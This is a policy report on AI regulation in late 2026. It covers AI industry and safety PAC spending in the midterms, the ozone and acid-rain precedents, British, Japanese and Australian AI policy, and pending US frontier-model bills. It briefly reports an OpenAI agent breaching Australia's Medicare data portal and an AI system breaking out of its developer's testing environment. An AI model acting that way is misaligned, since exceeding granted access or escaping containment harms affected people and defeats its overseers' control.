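Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and co-author of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores wasn't close to leading the Democratic primary when the network targeted him in November 2025, and Weigel thought the attack helped his campaign. Vlasto called Bores a tool of the effective altruism movement.

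Think Big spent $8.2 million against Bores. One of its attacks was about his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, although Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale backs Leading the Future. Jobs and Democracy spent $13.2 million for Bores by Citation Needed's count, or about $15 million by Sataua's. In total, outside groups spent more than $40 million on the race.

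Bores came second in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had spent $8.2 million to defeat Bores, but another supporter of AI rules won. Public First had spent more than that on the losing side. Adam Kovacevich of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress told Fortune (2026) that Bores's backers had hoped to take credit for sending an outspoken supporter of AI rules to Congress.

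The race may have mattered more as a warning, but other politicians could draw opposite lessons from it. Someone who writes an AI law may attract millions of dollars in attacks, and may also attract more money in support and become famous. Carson has promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". Public First can't afford to support very many people at $13 million each.

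### Contests involving Republicans

After New York, both networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told him that the networks had realised how unpopular AI was. A more ordinary explanation is that primaries have fewer voters and no party labels to guide them, so advertising is more likely to change the result.

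The table shows four of the November contests in which they did spend money, using figures from Sataua and the trackers.

| Contest | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $5.2 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost to Annie Andrews (D), 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost to Sam Forstag (D), 45.7% to 51.5% |
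| Florida, 25th District | Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R); Leading the Future: about $310,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Singer lost, 46.4% to 51.5% |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts beat Dan Osborn (independent), 50.3% to 43.7% |

The industry spent more on South Carolina than on any other competitive race in November. Part of the money came from Building the Future, a committee that Leading the Future's backers set up late in the campaign to support candidates who favour data centres. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Andrews used the support against her opponent by calling her "Data Center Darline". Fairshake rarely faced the risk that its support would be used against a candidate, because voters had no strong feelings about its product.

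In Florida, Public First had also spent $740,000 against Daniel Franzese, another Republican. Singer won the nomination, possibly with the network's help, but the network did not gain a new ally in Congress. In the general election, the group that wants stronger rules backed the Republican and the group that wants lighter ones backed the Democrat, which shows how little the networks' aims follow party lines.

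Public First could count the Nebraska victory of Senator Ricketts, who wants to keep advanced chips out of China, as a success. Fairshake, which is funded by crypto money, spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent, Osborn, about fifty times as much as Public First spent for Ricketts, so if money made the difference, most of it came from crypto.

### Whether the advertisements mentioned AI

Most of the candidate advertisements in the early primaries did not mention AI. Particle.news' *AI-Backed PACs Flood 2026 Primaries With Cash While Avoiding AI in Ads* reports that both networks focused on immigration, Trump and health care in Texas, North Carolina, New York and Illinois. In Illinois, for example, advertisements praised Democratic candidates for voting for the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, according to Political Bytes (2026).

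Groups seeking to influence AI policy have good reason to run campaign advertisements on other subjects, because they want their candidates to win and voters care more about health care than about AI. A candidate who wins with advertisements about immigration knows who paid for them, but has no mandate from voters to block or pass AI laws.

Advertisements that thank sitting politicians are more likely to mention technology. Urwin reported that Public First planned one praising Senator Marsha Blackburn's work on technology policy.

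### What the November results show about AI

Democrats won a majority in the House and gained nine seats in the Senate, where their side will hold 56 of 100. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Andrew Chow wrote in Time that anger over data centres had helped Democrats win (*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026).

The best evidence for an AI backlash comes from local ballots. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, in which they were not choosing between the parties' candidates. The measures probably appeared mostly in places where people were already angry, and none concerned frontier models.

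The congressional results are much harder to connect to AI, which Smith notes was rarely the headline issue of the campaign. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and a swing large enough to cost Republicans nine Senate seats would have defeated many candidates regardless of their views on AI. Stan, citing Fortune's count of the closest races, reports that most Republicans backed by either network lost. If voters had been punishing opponents of AI rules, the Republicans whom Public First supported should have done noticeably better. There were too few of them to draw a firm conclusion, but the simplest explanation is that they lost because they were Republicans.

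Wins and losses are also a poor measure of whether the money helped. Groups choose candidates who are likely to win, or races that are close, so the candidates they fund already differ from the others. Graham might have lost by more without the $5.2 million, and Ricketts might have won without any help from Public First.

There is no causal study yet of AI money in 2026. White separates safe seats from competitive ones, which removes the easiest way to exaggerate success but can't show what would have happened without the spending. In 2018 Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as canvassing and mail, and estimated that its average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. They found more evidence of persuasion in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels. This supports the networks' decision to spend early, though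 most of the experiments did not test television advertising on the scale that Bores faced.

A better test would be whether members who received the money, or feared it would be spent against them, changed their votes on AI, but Congress has held too few recorded votes on frontier models to measure that.

The industry's threat looks weaker than it did in 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan, even though OpenAI's president was one of the largest donors. Republicans nervous about supporting an AI bill can also take some comfort that Leading the Future spent nothing on direct attacks against Republicans, according to FEC filings. But it spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans, and it can hurt one by backing a primary rival. It also had just over $20 million left at the end of the campaign, enough for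 two more attacks as large as the one against Bores.

### Whether safety-minded donors are buying policy too

Public First's critics say its donors are buying policy, just as Andreessen and Brockman are. In Anthropic's case, this criticism extends David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture from lobbying to elections. Public First Action's secrecy about its donors makes the criticism harder to answer, because outsiders cannot check what the donors other than Anthropic stand to gain.

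Anthropic replies that it is correcting an imbalance. When it announced its gift, it said that "vast resources have flowed to political organizations that oppose these efforts", meaning efforts to mobilise people who understand what is at stake in AI. A legislator who faces an $8 million attack for writing a safety law has good reason to want help, and refusing to spend would leave only the other side funding campaigns. Polls show that most voters want more regulation than they have, so spending to protect a politician who supports it is easier to defend than spending to punish one.

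The reply is a better defence of the general aim than of a law's details. Voters who want safeguards have not chosen between a bill that overrides state laws and one that leaves them alone. In February, when Anthropic announced its gift, Public First Action opposed federal efforts to freeze the states' progress, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). But Anthropic's October draft bill would override state laws on frontier AI. A politician who had accepted Public First's help could reasonably wonder which kind of bill the donors expected.

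The imbalance doesn't justify hiding the donors either. A network that wants AI developers to be more open could publish the names of its large donors without waiting for a law, though it would lose those who insist on secrecy. Legislators can also test Anthropic's motives by asking it to support a clause that would hurt its business, such as a power to delay its releases.

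## When light-touch governments have regulated: earlier decades and other countries

Governments that dislike regulation have sometimes adopted it anyway, even for industries with the money to oppose it. Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 promising to cut federal rules, but in 1988 he ratified a treaty limiting the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. His successor, George H. W. Bush, signed the law that cut acid rain. On AI, Britain, Japan and Australia relied mainly on existing law and voluntary guidance in the early 2020s, but by late 2026 their policies had diverged.

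Recording the same five things for each case helps show what made the difference: the event that triggered action, the position of the leading firms, the cost of compliance, the sponsor inside the government and the form of the rule.

### Reagan and the ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Reagan's first appointees at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had little interest in going further, and DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search for substitutes.

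A lawsuit and a discovery revived the issue of regulating CFCs. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA for failing to act under the Clean Air Act and won a settlement that gave the agency a deadline for deciding whether to regulate. In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40%. The discovery made the public take the problem seriously, but Richard Benedick, who led the American side in the treaty talks, recalls in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that negotiators deliberately set the ozone hole aside because nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused it.

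By early 1987 Reagan's cabinet had split over how to regulate the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. Lee Thomas, who ran the EPA, and Secretary of State George Shultz wanted deep cuts. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel, the White House science adviser and officials in the budget office objected, citing the cost and the scientific uncertainty. In May the press reported that Hodel favoured "personal protection", such as hats and sunglasses. Hodel denied offering this as an alternative to a treaty, but the reports drew ridicule that damaged his side. A week later the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution urging a strong agreement.

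Benedick gives much of the credit for the outcome to a cost-benefit study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers. It found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls, even using industry's cost estimates. Reagan had ordered agencies to justify major rules in this way, so opponents in his cabinet could hardly reject the method. He sided with Thomas and Shultz in June. The EPA later estimated the long-run benefit to the United States at about $3.6 trillion and the cost at $21 billion, figures that Cass Sunstein reproduces in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). The estimated benefit if the United States acted alone was still about $1.4 trillion.

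In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the late 1990s. The US Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0 on March 14, 1988.

DuPont changed its position in stages. In September 1986 it endorsed an international limit on CFCs. It expected the EPA to regulate and preferred a treaty to a rule that bound only American producers, as the 1978 ban had. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it was better placed than most rivals to sell substitutes. Yet on March 4, 1988, its chief executive told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. The day after the Senate vote, a scientific panel organised by NASA reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

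Reagan and the Senate committed the United States to the Montreal Protocol's 50% cut in CFCs while DuPont was still disputing the need for one. DuPont's change of position, often given as the reason the treaty passed, is therefore only part of the explanation.

### Bush and acid rain

Reagan never accepted a similar rule on acid rain, which comes largely from the sulphur dioxide that coal-fired power stations emit. William Ruckelshaus, then head of the EPA, pressed for a limited programme in 1983. The budget director, David Stockman, thought it would cost far too much for the lakes it would save, and in January 1984 Reagan offered more money for research instead. Support from a senior official was therefore not enough. The costs would have fallen on coal states in the Midwest and Appalachia, while much of the benefit would have gone to New England and Canada. Robert Byrd, who led the Senate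 Democrats and represented the coal state of West Virginia, opposed controls.

Political leadership changed before the policy did. Bush promised in the 1988 campaign to be an environmental president. In January 1989, George Mitchell of Maine, who had campaigned for controls for years, replaced Byrd as Senate majority leader.

The design of the rules also changed. They now limited total emissions and let companies trade permits, where before they had told power stations which equipment to install. Each permit allowed its owner to emit one ton of sulphur dioxide. A company that could cut its emissions cheaply could sell its spare permits to one that couldn't. Suppose two power stations must each cut 1,000 tons, at a cost of $200 a ton for one and $600 for the other. If each makes its own cuts, the total cost is $800,000. If the cheaper one cuts 2,000 tons and sells its spare permits to the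 other, the same reduction costs $400,000.

Economists had proposed emissions trading for decades. *Project 88*, a 1988 report sponsored by the senators Tim Wirth, a Democrat, and John Heinz, a Republican, brought the idea to policymakers' attention. Staff at the Environmental Defense Fund worked out the details with the White House, where Bush's counsel, C. Boyden Gray, championed trading. It let a Republican president keep an environmental promise without having officials choose each company's technology.

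The permits also helped Mitchell and the White House win votes. The government gave nearly all of them to power companies for free, and Congress awarded extra ones to power stations in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio. Byrd still tried to add compensation for coal miners who lost their jobs, but Bush threatened a veto and the amendment failed 49 to 50. The Senate then passed its bill 89 to 11, and the House passed its own 401 to 21. Bush signed the final law in November 1990.

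Compliance cost much less than expected. Lauraine Chestnut and David Mills estimated in 2005 that the programme would cost about $3 billion a year by 2010, less than half the original forecast, and bring annual benefits of $122 billion. Permits sold for less than $70 each at the government's 1996 auction, compared with forecasts of several hundred dollars.

Trading gets too much of the credit for this. Congress had deregulated the railways in 1980, which made it cheaper to carry low-sulphur coal from Wyoming to power stations in the Midwest. Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins point out this irony in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (2013). They also find it ironic that most of the benefits came from fewer deaths from fine particles in the air, which had not been the law's main purpose.

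Republicans later turned against permit trading, even though it was a Republican invention. In 2009 the House voted 219 to 212 for a bill to trade carbon permits, with only eight Republicans in favour, and the party's leaders attacked the idea as "cap and tax". The history of market mechanisms may therefore not help a sponsor who borrows one today to win over anyone on the right.

### Britain's missing AI bill

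Britain's Conservative government set out a light-touch approach to AI in 2023, under which existing regulators would apply existing law. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to place binding rules on the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. It repeated the aim in that year's King's Speech, which lists a government's planned laws, but no bill followed. Ministers first delayed the legislation, partly to see what the Trump administration would do, and then talked of a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

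By September 2026 the UK government was less confident in the existing law. A spokesperson warned against assuming that it would stay adequate as AI became more capable, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) writes that the government hoped to lead other countries on regulation but could not settle how far its own rules should go or which risks they should cover.

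In October ministers instead proposed adding a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. That would be more power over developers than the Trump administration has asked Congress for, and ministers could pursue it without introducing an AI bill.

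The British government was still rejecting a general AI law in December. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that such a law was "not something any one country could pass" and could cut Britain off from the newest models. The interview followed a week of warnings from the prime minister and MI6, the foreign intelligence service (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

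Reynolds's fear has some basis. In 2024 Meta withheld new models from the European Union and Apple delayed its AI features there, both citing European rules, and Britain is a smaller market. But both companies launched AI products in the EU the following year. Britain could also lose access without passing any law. In June 2026 the American government temporarily restricted foreign users' access to Anthropic's Fable 5. The argument also depends on what the law would require. A developer that already reports incidents to California would have little reason to leave Britain if it had to send the same reports to the British government.

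The AI Security Institute, a British government body set up in 2023, tests leading models before release, which gives officials information that many governments lack. Developers cooperate voluntarily, so ministers may worry that compelling them would make them less cooperative. But the voluntary arrangement is also fragile, because a developer can end it.

### Japan's duty to cooperate

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025 with opposition support, but the Act compels companies to do hardly anything. It set up a headquarters under the prime minister, with every minister as a member, which it ordered to write a national AI plan. Companies have a duty to cooperate with government policy, but the Act as passed contains no fines. When AI harms people's rights, officials can investigate and then give advice and guidance.

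Japan passed the Act without an accident or scandal to prompt it. The governing Liberal Democratic Party wanted the country to be the world's most "AI-friendly" and worried that it was falling behind. A government survey had found that only 9% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States. Ministers hoped an official framework would reassure a cautious public and encourage people to use AI. The law cost companies almost nothing, so they had no reason to fight it.

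A duty that carries no penalty has more force in Japan than it would in the United States. Japanese ministries have long used "administrative guidance", informal requests that companies usually follow because they will need the ministry's goodwill later. This works best on domestic firms, and most frontier AI developers are American.

An early test came in January 2026, when Japan's Cabinet Office asked Elon Musk's company X to stop its Grok chatbot from producing sexualised images of real people. X restricted the feature that month. Japan doesn't deserve much of the credit, because other governments were demanding the same thing and Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation that could end in a large fine.

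The Act's main lesson for an American sponsor is that the number of AI laws a government passes is a poor measure of its willingness to restrict AI. The Act shows that a light-touch government will readily pass AI legislation that creates offices and plans. Such a law makes a later restriction easier only if the new offices collect information that a regulator could use.

### Australia's reversal

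Australia has reversed its policy on AI regulation twice. In September 2024 its Labor government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. The Productivity Commission, an official economic adviser, recommended against them in August 2025 because it feared they would discourage innovation, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026). In December 2025 the government published a National AI Plan that dropped the guardrails and relied on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute.

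Seven months later the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced mandatory national AI standards in *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney. He set up an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate them and promised legislation for early 2027. The law firm White & Case called this a reversal. Policy did reverse for data centres, which would have to underwrite new power supplies, pay their full share of grid connections and put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out. Albanese also promised artists control over whether AI companies could train on their work. He said little about the safety of the models themselves, and said it was "not our goal to try and legislate for every possible eventuality or risk". Five days later the government published a list of consumer safety priorities. According to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course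 on AI regulation and policy* (2026), they included a "digital duty of care" that would make AI companies build in safety from the start.

Albanese didn't know at the time that an OpenAI agent had already breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. OpenAI told the government in September.

The political effect of OpenAI's Medicare breach was much greater than its direct harm. Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but its direct implications "minor", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Within weeks ministers were considering compulsory reporting of security breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). On November 10 they announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. ABC News' *Australia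 to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) presents the plan as a response to the breach. The regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that broke safety rules, refused independent checks of their models by the AI Safety Institute, or failed to report incidents "rapidly".

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), explains why a minor breach worried officials so much. It found that procedures for cyber incidents were designed for malicious attackers. Nobody was sure how novel the event was, so officials did not consider its wider policy implications early on. The review called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate" but the company's later cooperation constructive.

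The review made 18 recommendations, and the government says it has accepted them all. One asks ministers only to "consider" mandatory, time-limited reports of safety incidents, including those where a model misbehaves without any attack. The November announcement went further by promising penalties. Another recommendation suggests considering a criminal offence for a company that failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harm its model caused. This would close a gap in hacking laws, which require intent. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, argued that no one should be able to say they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

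Australia was already turning towards regulation before the breach, as Albanese's speech showed. The breach shifted the focus from electricity and copyright to the behaviour of AI models. This happened quickly partly because an office was already working on AI legislation and had a date for introducing it, so in Kingdon's terms a proposal was available when the problem arose.

Albanese and Reynolds both govern countries that depend on American models, but they draw opposite conclusions from this. Albanese argued that AI companies need Australia's land, sunlight and power, so "we can set the terms". PM&C's review likewise recommends attracting developers' research and training to Australia to "maximise leverage" over them. This may prove optimistic, since a company can build its next data centre in another country. None of the promised rules had become law by early December 2026.

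Australia is also a less demanding test than the United States. Albanese's government had already banned social media for children under 16 and was proud of the ban. Its light-touch approach to AI was a recent economic judgement, which is easier to abandon than a principle a party has campaigned on.

### The five cases side by side

| Case | Triggering event | Leading firms | Cost of compliance | Sponsor inside government | Form of the rule |
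|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 1987 | Ozone hole, plus a court settlement with a deadline | DuPont accepted limits in 1986 and a full phase-out only in 1988 | About $21 billion over the long run | Lee Thomas and George Shultz | Treaty with staged cuts and trade penalties |
| Acid rain, 1990 | No single event; a campaign promise and a new Senate leader | Many power companies opposed it | About $3 billion a year, under half the forecast | President Bush and C. Boyden Gray | Emissions cap with tradable permits |
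| Britain, AI | Growing security warnings, but nothing decisive | Minister fears they would withhold new models | Unmeasured; possible loss of access | Ministers divided | Voluntary testing; inspection power proposed |
| Japan, AI | None; worry about slow adoption | Little reason to object | Close to nothing | Liberal Democratic Party leaders | Duty to cooperate, with no fines |
| Australia, AI | Medicare breach, after the turn had begun | OpenAI cooperated after disclosure | High for data centres; unmeasured for model safety | Anthony Albanese | Mandatory standards and a regulator, promised for 2027 |

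A dramatic event was neither necessary nor sufficient for regulation. Congress acted on acid rain without one, and Britain has seen the same AI incidents as Australia but has not passed a law. Governments didn't need the consent of the firms they regulated either, although DuPont's partial support made the ozone treaty easier to defend.

In all four cases where a government adopted or promised a rule, it had a committed sponsor with real authority, and Britain had no such sponsor. But Ruckelshaus had held the same job as Thomas and still lost to Stockman. The main difference was that Thomas had an analysis showing benefits far above the costs, in a form that Reagan's economists accepted, while Ruckelshaus was asking coal states to pay for benefits that Stockman considered trivial.

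Five cases are too few to establish a rule about five conditions, especially since writers on regulation tend to remember the successful ones. The comparison between ozone and acid rain is the most informative because Reagan made both decisions, with the same general dislike of regulation. But Stockman left the budget office in 1985 and several other senior advisers had changed by 1987, which may partly explain why the decisions differed.

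### Where AI differs

Scientists could measure ozone from the ground and from satellites, and doctors knew that ultraviolet light causes skin cancer. There is no comparable measure of the danger from advanced AI. Researchers can count break-ins by AI agents and estimate what they cost, but those figures are little help in estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Economists repeating the 1987 analysis for a general AI law could get almost any answer by changing the probability they assumed for a catastrophe.

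AI firms also have far more to lose than DuPont did. DuPont could give up 2% of its revenue and hope to earn some of it back from substitutes. Frontier models are the main business of Anthropic and OpenAI, and no safer product that does the same job is available yet. Anthropic's annualised revenue of $65 billion in August 2026 comes to about $5.4 billion a month. If holding back a new model for a month cost the company a tenth of that, it would lose $540 million. Six such delays across the industry would cost more than a year of the acid rain programme. An outside audit that didn't hold up a release would cost a small fraction of this, so DuPont's example is more encouraging for audits than for licences.

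A rival power complicates AI policy in a way that has no close parallel in the ozone case. American and European chemical companies distrusted each other, and Europeans suspected that DuPont had secretly developed substitutes, but military leaders did not expect CFCs to decide a war. The ozone treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and from 1990 richer members also paid poorer ones to comply. China joined in 1991. American chip controls also put pressure on China, but they are meant to slow its AI industry, not to reward it for accepting shared rules.

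Tradable permits don't transfer well to AI either. They worked for sulphur dioxide because one ton was roughly interchangeable with another and chimney monitors could measure emissions. No one has a comparable unit for AI risk. Governments could issue permits for the computing power used in training, but two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in what they can do and how they tend to behave. A company that bought extra permits might also create a danger that its competitors' lower use of computing power would not offset.

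### What a sponsor can still use

The acid rain programme could let companies choose how to comply because officials could measure the results accurately. Power stations had to install continuous monitors and send the data to the EPA. If a station emitted more than its permits allowed, its owner paid $2,000 for each extra ton and had to make up the difference. The White House accord also lets companies choose their own controls, but its auditors report to company boards. A sponsor who wants to offer Republicans the same freedom of method should ask in return that companies send their data to the government.

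Cost-benefit analysis fails for a general law but is still worth doing for a narrow duty such as incident reporting. The cost of a report is mostly staff time, and an analyst could estimate how much damage a three-month delay in disclosure might do, as in the Medicare case. Such an estimate would suit a White House that objects to burdens on business, provided someone there wants to use it. Susie Wiles and Scott Bessent played a role like Thomas's and Shultz's over the June 2026 order by arguing that the government should see new models first.

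Companies are most likely to accept a rule when they expect a worse one. DuPont backed a treaty because the EPA, under its court settlement, might otherwise have regulated American producers alone. State laws now put similar pressure on AI developers, and federal preemption would remove it. This history supports advocates who want to keep state laws in force until a federal duty is working.

The Montreal Protocol also handled a weak first step unusually well. Its 50% cut was too small to save the ozone layer, but the treaty scheduled regular scientific reviews and let a large majority of members tighten the cuts on chemicals it already covered, without each country ratifying them again. By 1992 the members had agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 1996. A modest AI law could copy this by letting an agency raise its testing standards after each review, within limits that Congress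 sets. Under Anthropic's October 2026 draft, by contrast, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for the evaluators. Thune and other Republicans who distrust official discretion would resist giving an agency this power. But securing it is probably a better use of a sponsor's bargaining strength than securing a stricter initial standard, because Congress may not pass a second AI law for years.

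## Estimating whether a federal AI bill can pass

In early December 2026 Congress had four main proposals for regulating frontier models: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and an unpublished bill by Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. They have almost no chance of passing in their present form. The next Congress begins on January 3, 2027 (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026), and any bill that hasn't become law by then lapses. It is more realistic to ask whether the new Congress will pass a reintroduced version before its term ends in January 2029.

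Someone deciding whether to spend a year working on a federal AI bill needs at least a rough estimate of the probability that it will pass. Estimating the probability of clearing each stage also shows which stage is the main obstacle.

### How the bills compare

Hashim and colleagues compared three of the bills on December 4. Each bill would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None of the three would override stronger state laws, and Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The table adds the Thune–Klobuchar bill and the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which had more Republican sponsors than any of the three.

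| Bill | Who tests models | Power to block a model | Limits on capability growth | State laws | Republican sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Licensed outside verifiers | Emergency orders from the Commerce Secretary | No general limit | Overrides some rules on catastrophic risk | Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin, Erin Houchin |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Outside verifiers | Yes | No direct limit | Stronger laws survive | None |
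| MONITOR Act | Outside verifiers | No release without approval | No direct limit | Stronger laws survive | None |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block a release | Officials can set them | Stronger laws survive | Celeste Maloy |
| Thune–Klobuchar | Voluntary testing before release | In one reported Senate draft | None announced | Overridden in the same draft | Thune |

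### What three Republicans agreed to in July

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with Democrat Lori Trahan. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists Franklin, Houchin and two more Democrats as the other sponsors. Franklin presented the bill as light-touch, saying it would spare startups and cover only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is fairly strict on those companies.

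The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its duties grow with the developer's size. A "large" developer is one that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it followed the framework. A "very large" developer has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. It would also have to hire a verifier, licensed by a new Under Secretary for AI Security, to judge whether the framework was good enough, since a developer could fully comply with a poor one.

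Verifiers would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, whereas auditors under the White House accord report to the company's board. Verifiers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that it would contribute, in one incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody can estimate that risk reliably, so two competent verifiers could disagree.

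The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the company received it and last up to 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to rule. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with new findings. Judges could overturn a final order if it was arbitrary, but they could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional one. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

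These orders would also become the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would probably welcome that protection after the administration suddenly restricted Anthropic's Fable 5, but Trump might not, since he has claimed sole authority over AI. A sponsor who wants him to sign the bill should consider dropping this clause before weakening any duty on companies.

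The preemption of state laws in the bill's July text has no end date. Roll Call reported in September that it would last three years, but that limit comes from an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. The July text covers fewer subjects than that draft. States could not impose new duties on developers over disclosure, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk, but they could still protect children and regulate how companies use AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says this narrowing persuaded Public Knowledge, a consumer group, to back the bill. In September the group also signed the letter from ARI (2026) and others asking Congress to let states exceed federal rules, so it may have accepted the preemption without liking it.

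The bill has weaknesses that a new version could fix. Officials could raise the thresholds for company size and computing power but not lower them, so dangerous models could fall outside the law as training gets cheaper. The largest developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the government licensed the first one. If licensing took a year, verification might not start until two years after the bill became law, though the emergency power would have no such delay. The bill creates no new liability for harm that a model causes, and it shields licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

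### What Trahan's revision gained and lost

By December Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act so that it would not override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three current bills, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. No Republican sponsors the bill, including Obernolte, although Trahan says the two are still talking.

Preemption was probably a large part of what the Republicans wanted, but perhaps not for all of them. Houchin justified the July bill by pointing out that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. "Innovation and guardrails are not opposites," she said in a statement published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Her argument works just as well without preemption, so she may be easier to win back than Obernolte, who led the work on a national framework.

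### Two stronger bills from Democrats and one Republican

Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. In September he had praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies and said a law should require it (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). His bill goes further and would require companies to get approval before they release an advanced model, a requirement that the June 2026 executive order expressly ruled out. It also has no Republican sponsor, so of the current bills it probably has the least chance of Trump's signature.

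The SAFE AI Act, by Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would give officials the widest powers. Government evaluators would test models before internal use and before release, and models would have to meet government standards. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a model's capabilities grew, or the inputs to its development, and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

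The power to halt a dangerous model would start almost immediately, but some measures would be delayed by 18 months. If Trump signed the bill in December 2027, those measures would begin in June 2029, five months after he left office. A sponsor could use this delay to reassure Republicans who worry about burdening companies during his term.

Maloy, a Utah Republican, gave modest reasons for supporting the bill in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). She said it would give companies clear rules, bring in "an outside set of eyes" and leave room for Utah's own safeguards. The last point has some force in Utah, where the White House helped defeat the state's frontier AI bill in February. She did not mention liability or limits on capability growth, so her co-sponsors shouldn't assume she would fight for those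 clauses if the president attacked them.

### The Senate bill without a public text

Thune and Klobuchar's bill builds on one that cleared committee in the previous Congress, aides told Roll Call. The earlier bill never became law. Reports about the new bill are hard to reconcile. On September 14, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Senate negotiators wanted a power to block unsafe models and a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm. Their draft, which probably came from the same talks as Thune and Klobuchar's bill, would also have overridden state AI laws. But nine days later, Thune described a bill with voluntary testing.

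A forecaster has to decide which version of the bill to assess. Including the blocking power would attract more Democrats but might lose Thune's support, while making testing voluntary would be more likely to keep his support but would attract fewer Democrats. The Senate talks stalled before either version came to a vote.

### Starting from the usual failure rate

In a typical recent Congress, roughly 2% of introduced bills become law under their own number. AI bills compete with the others for time. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

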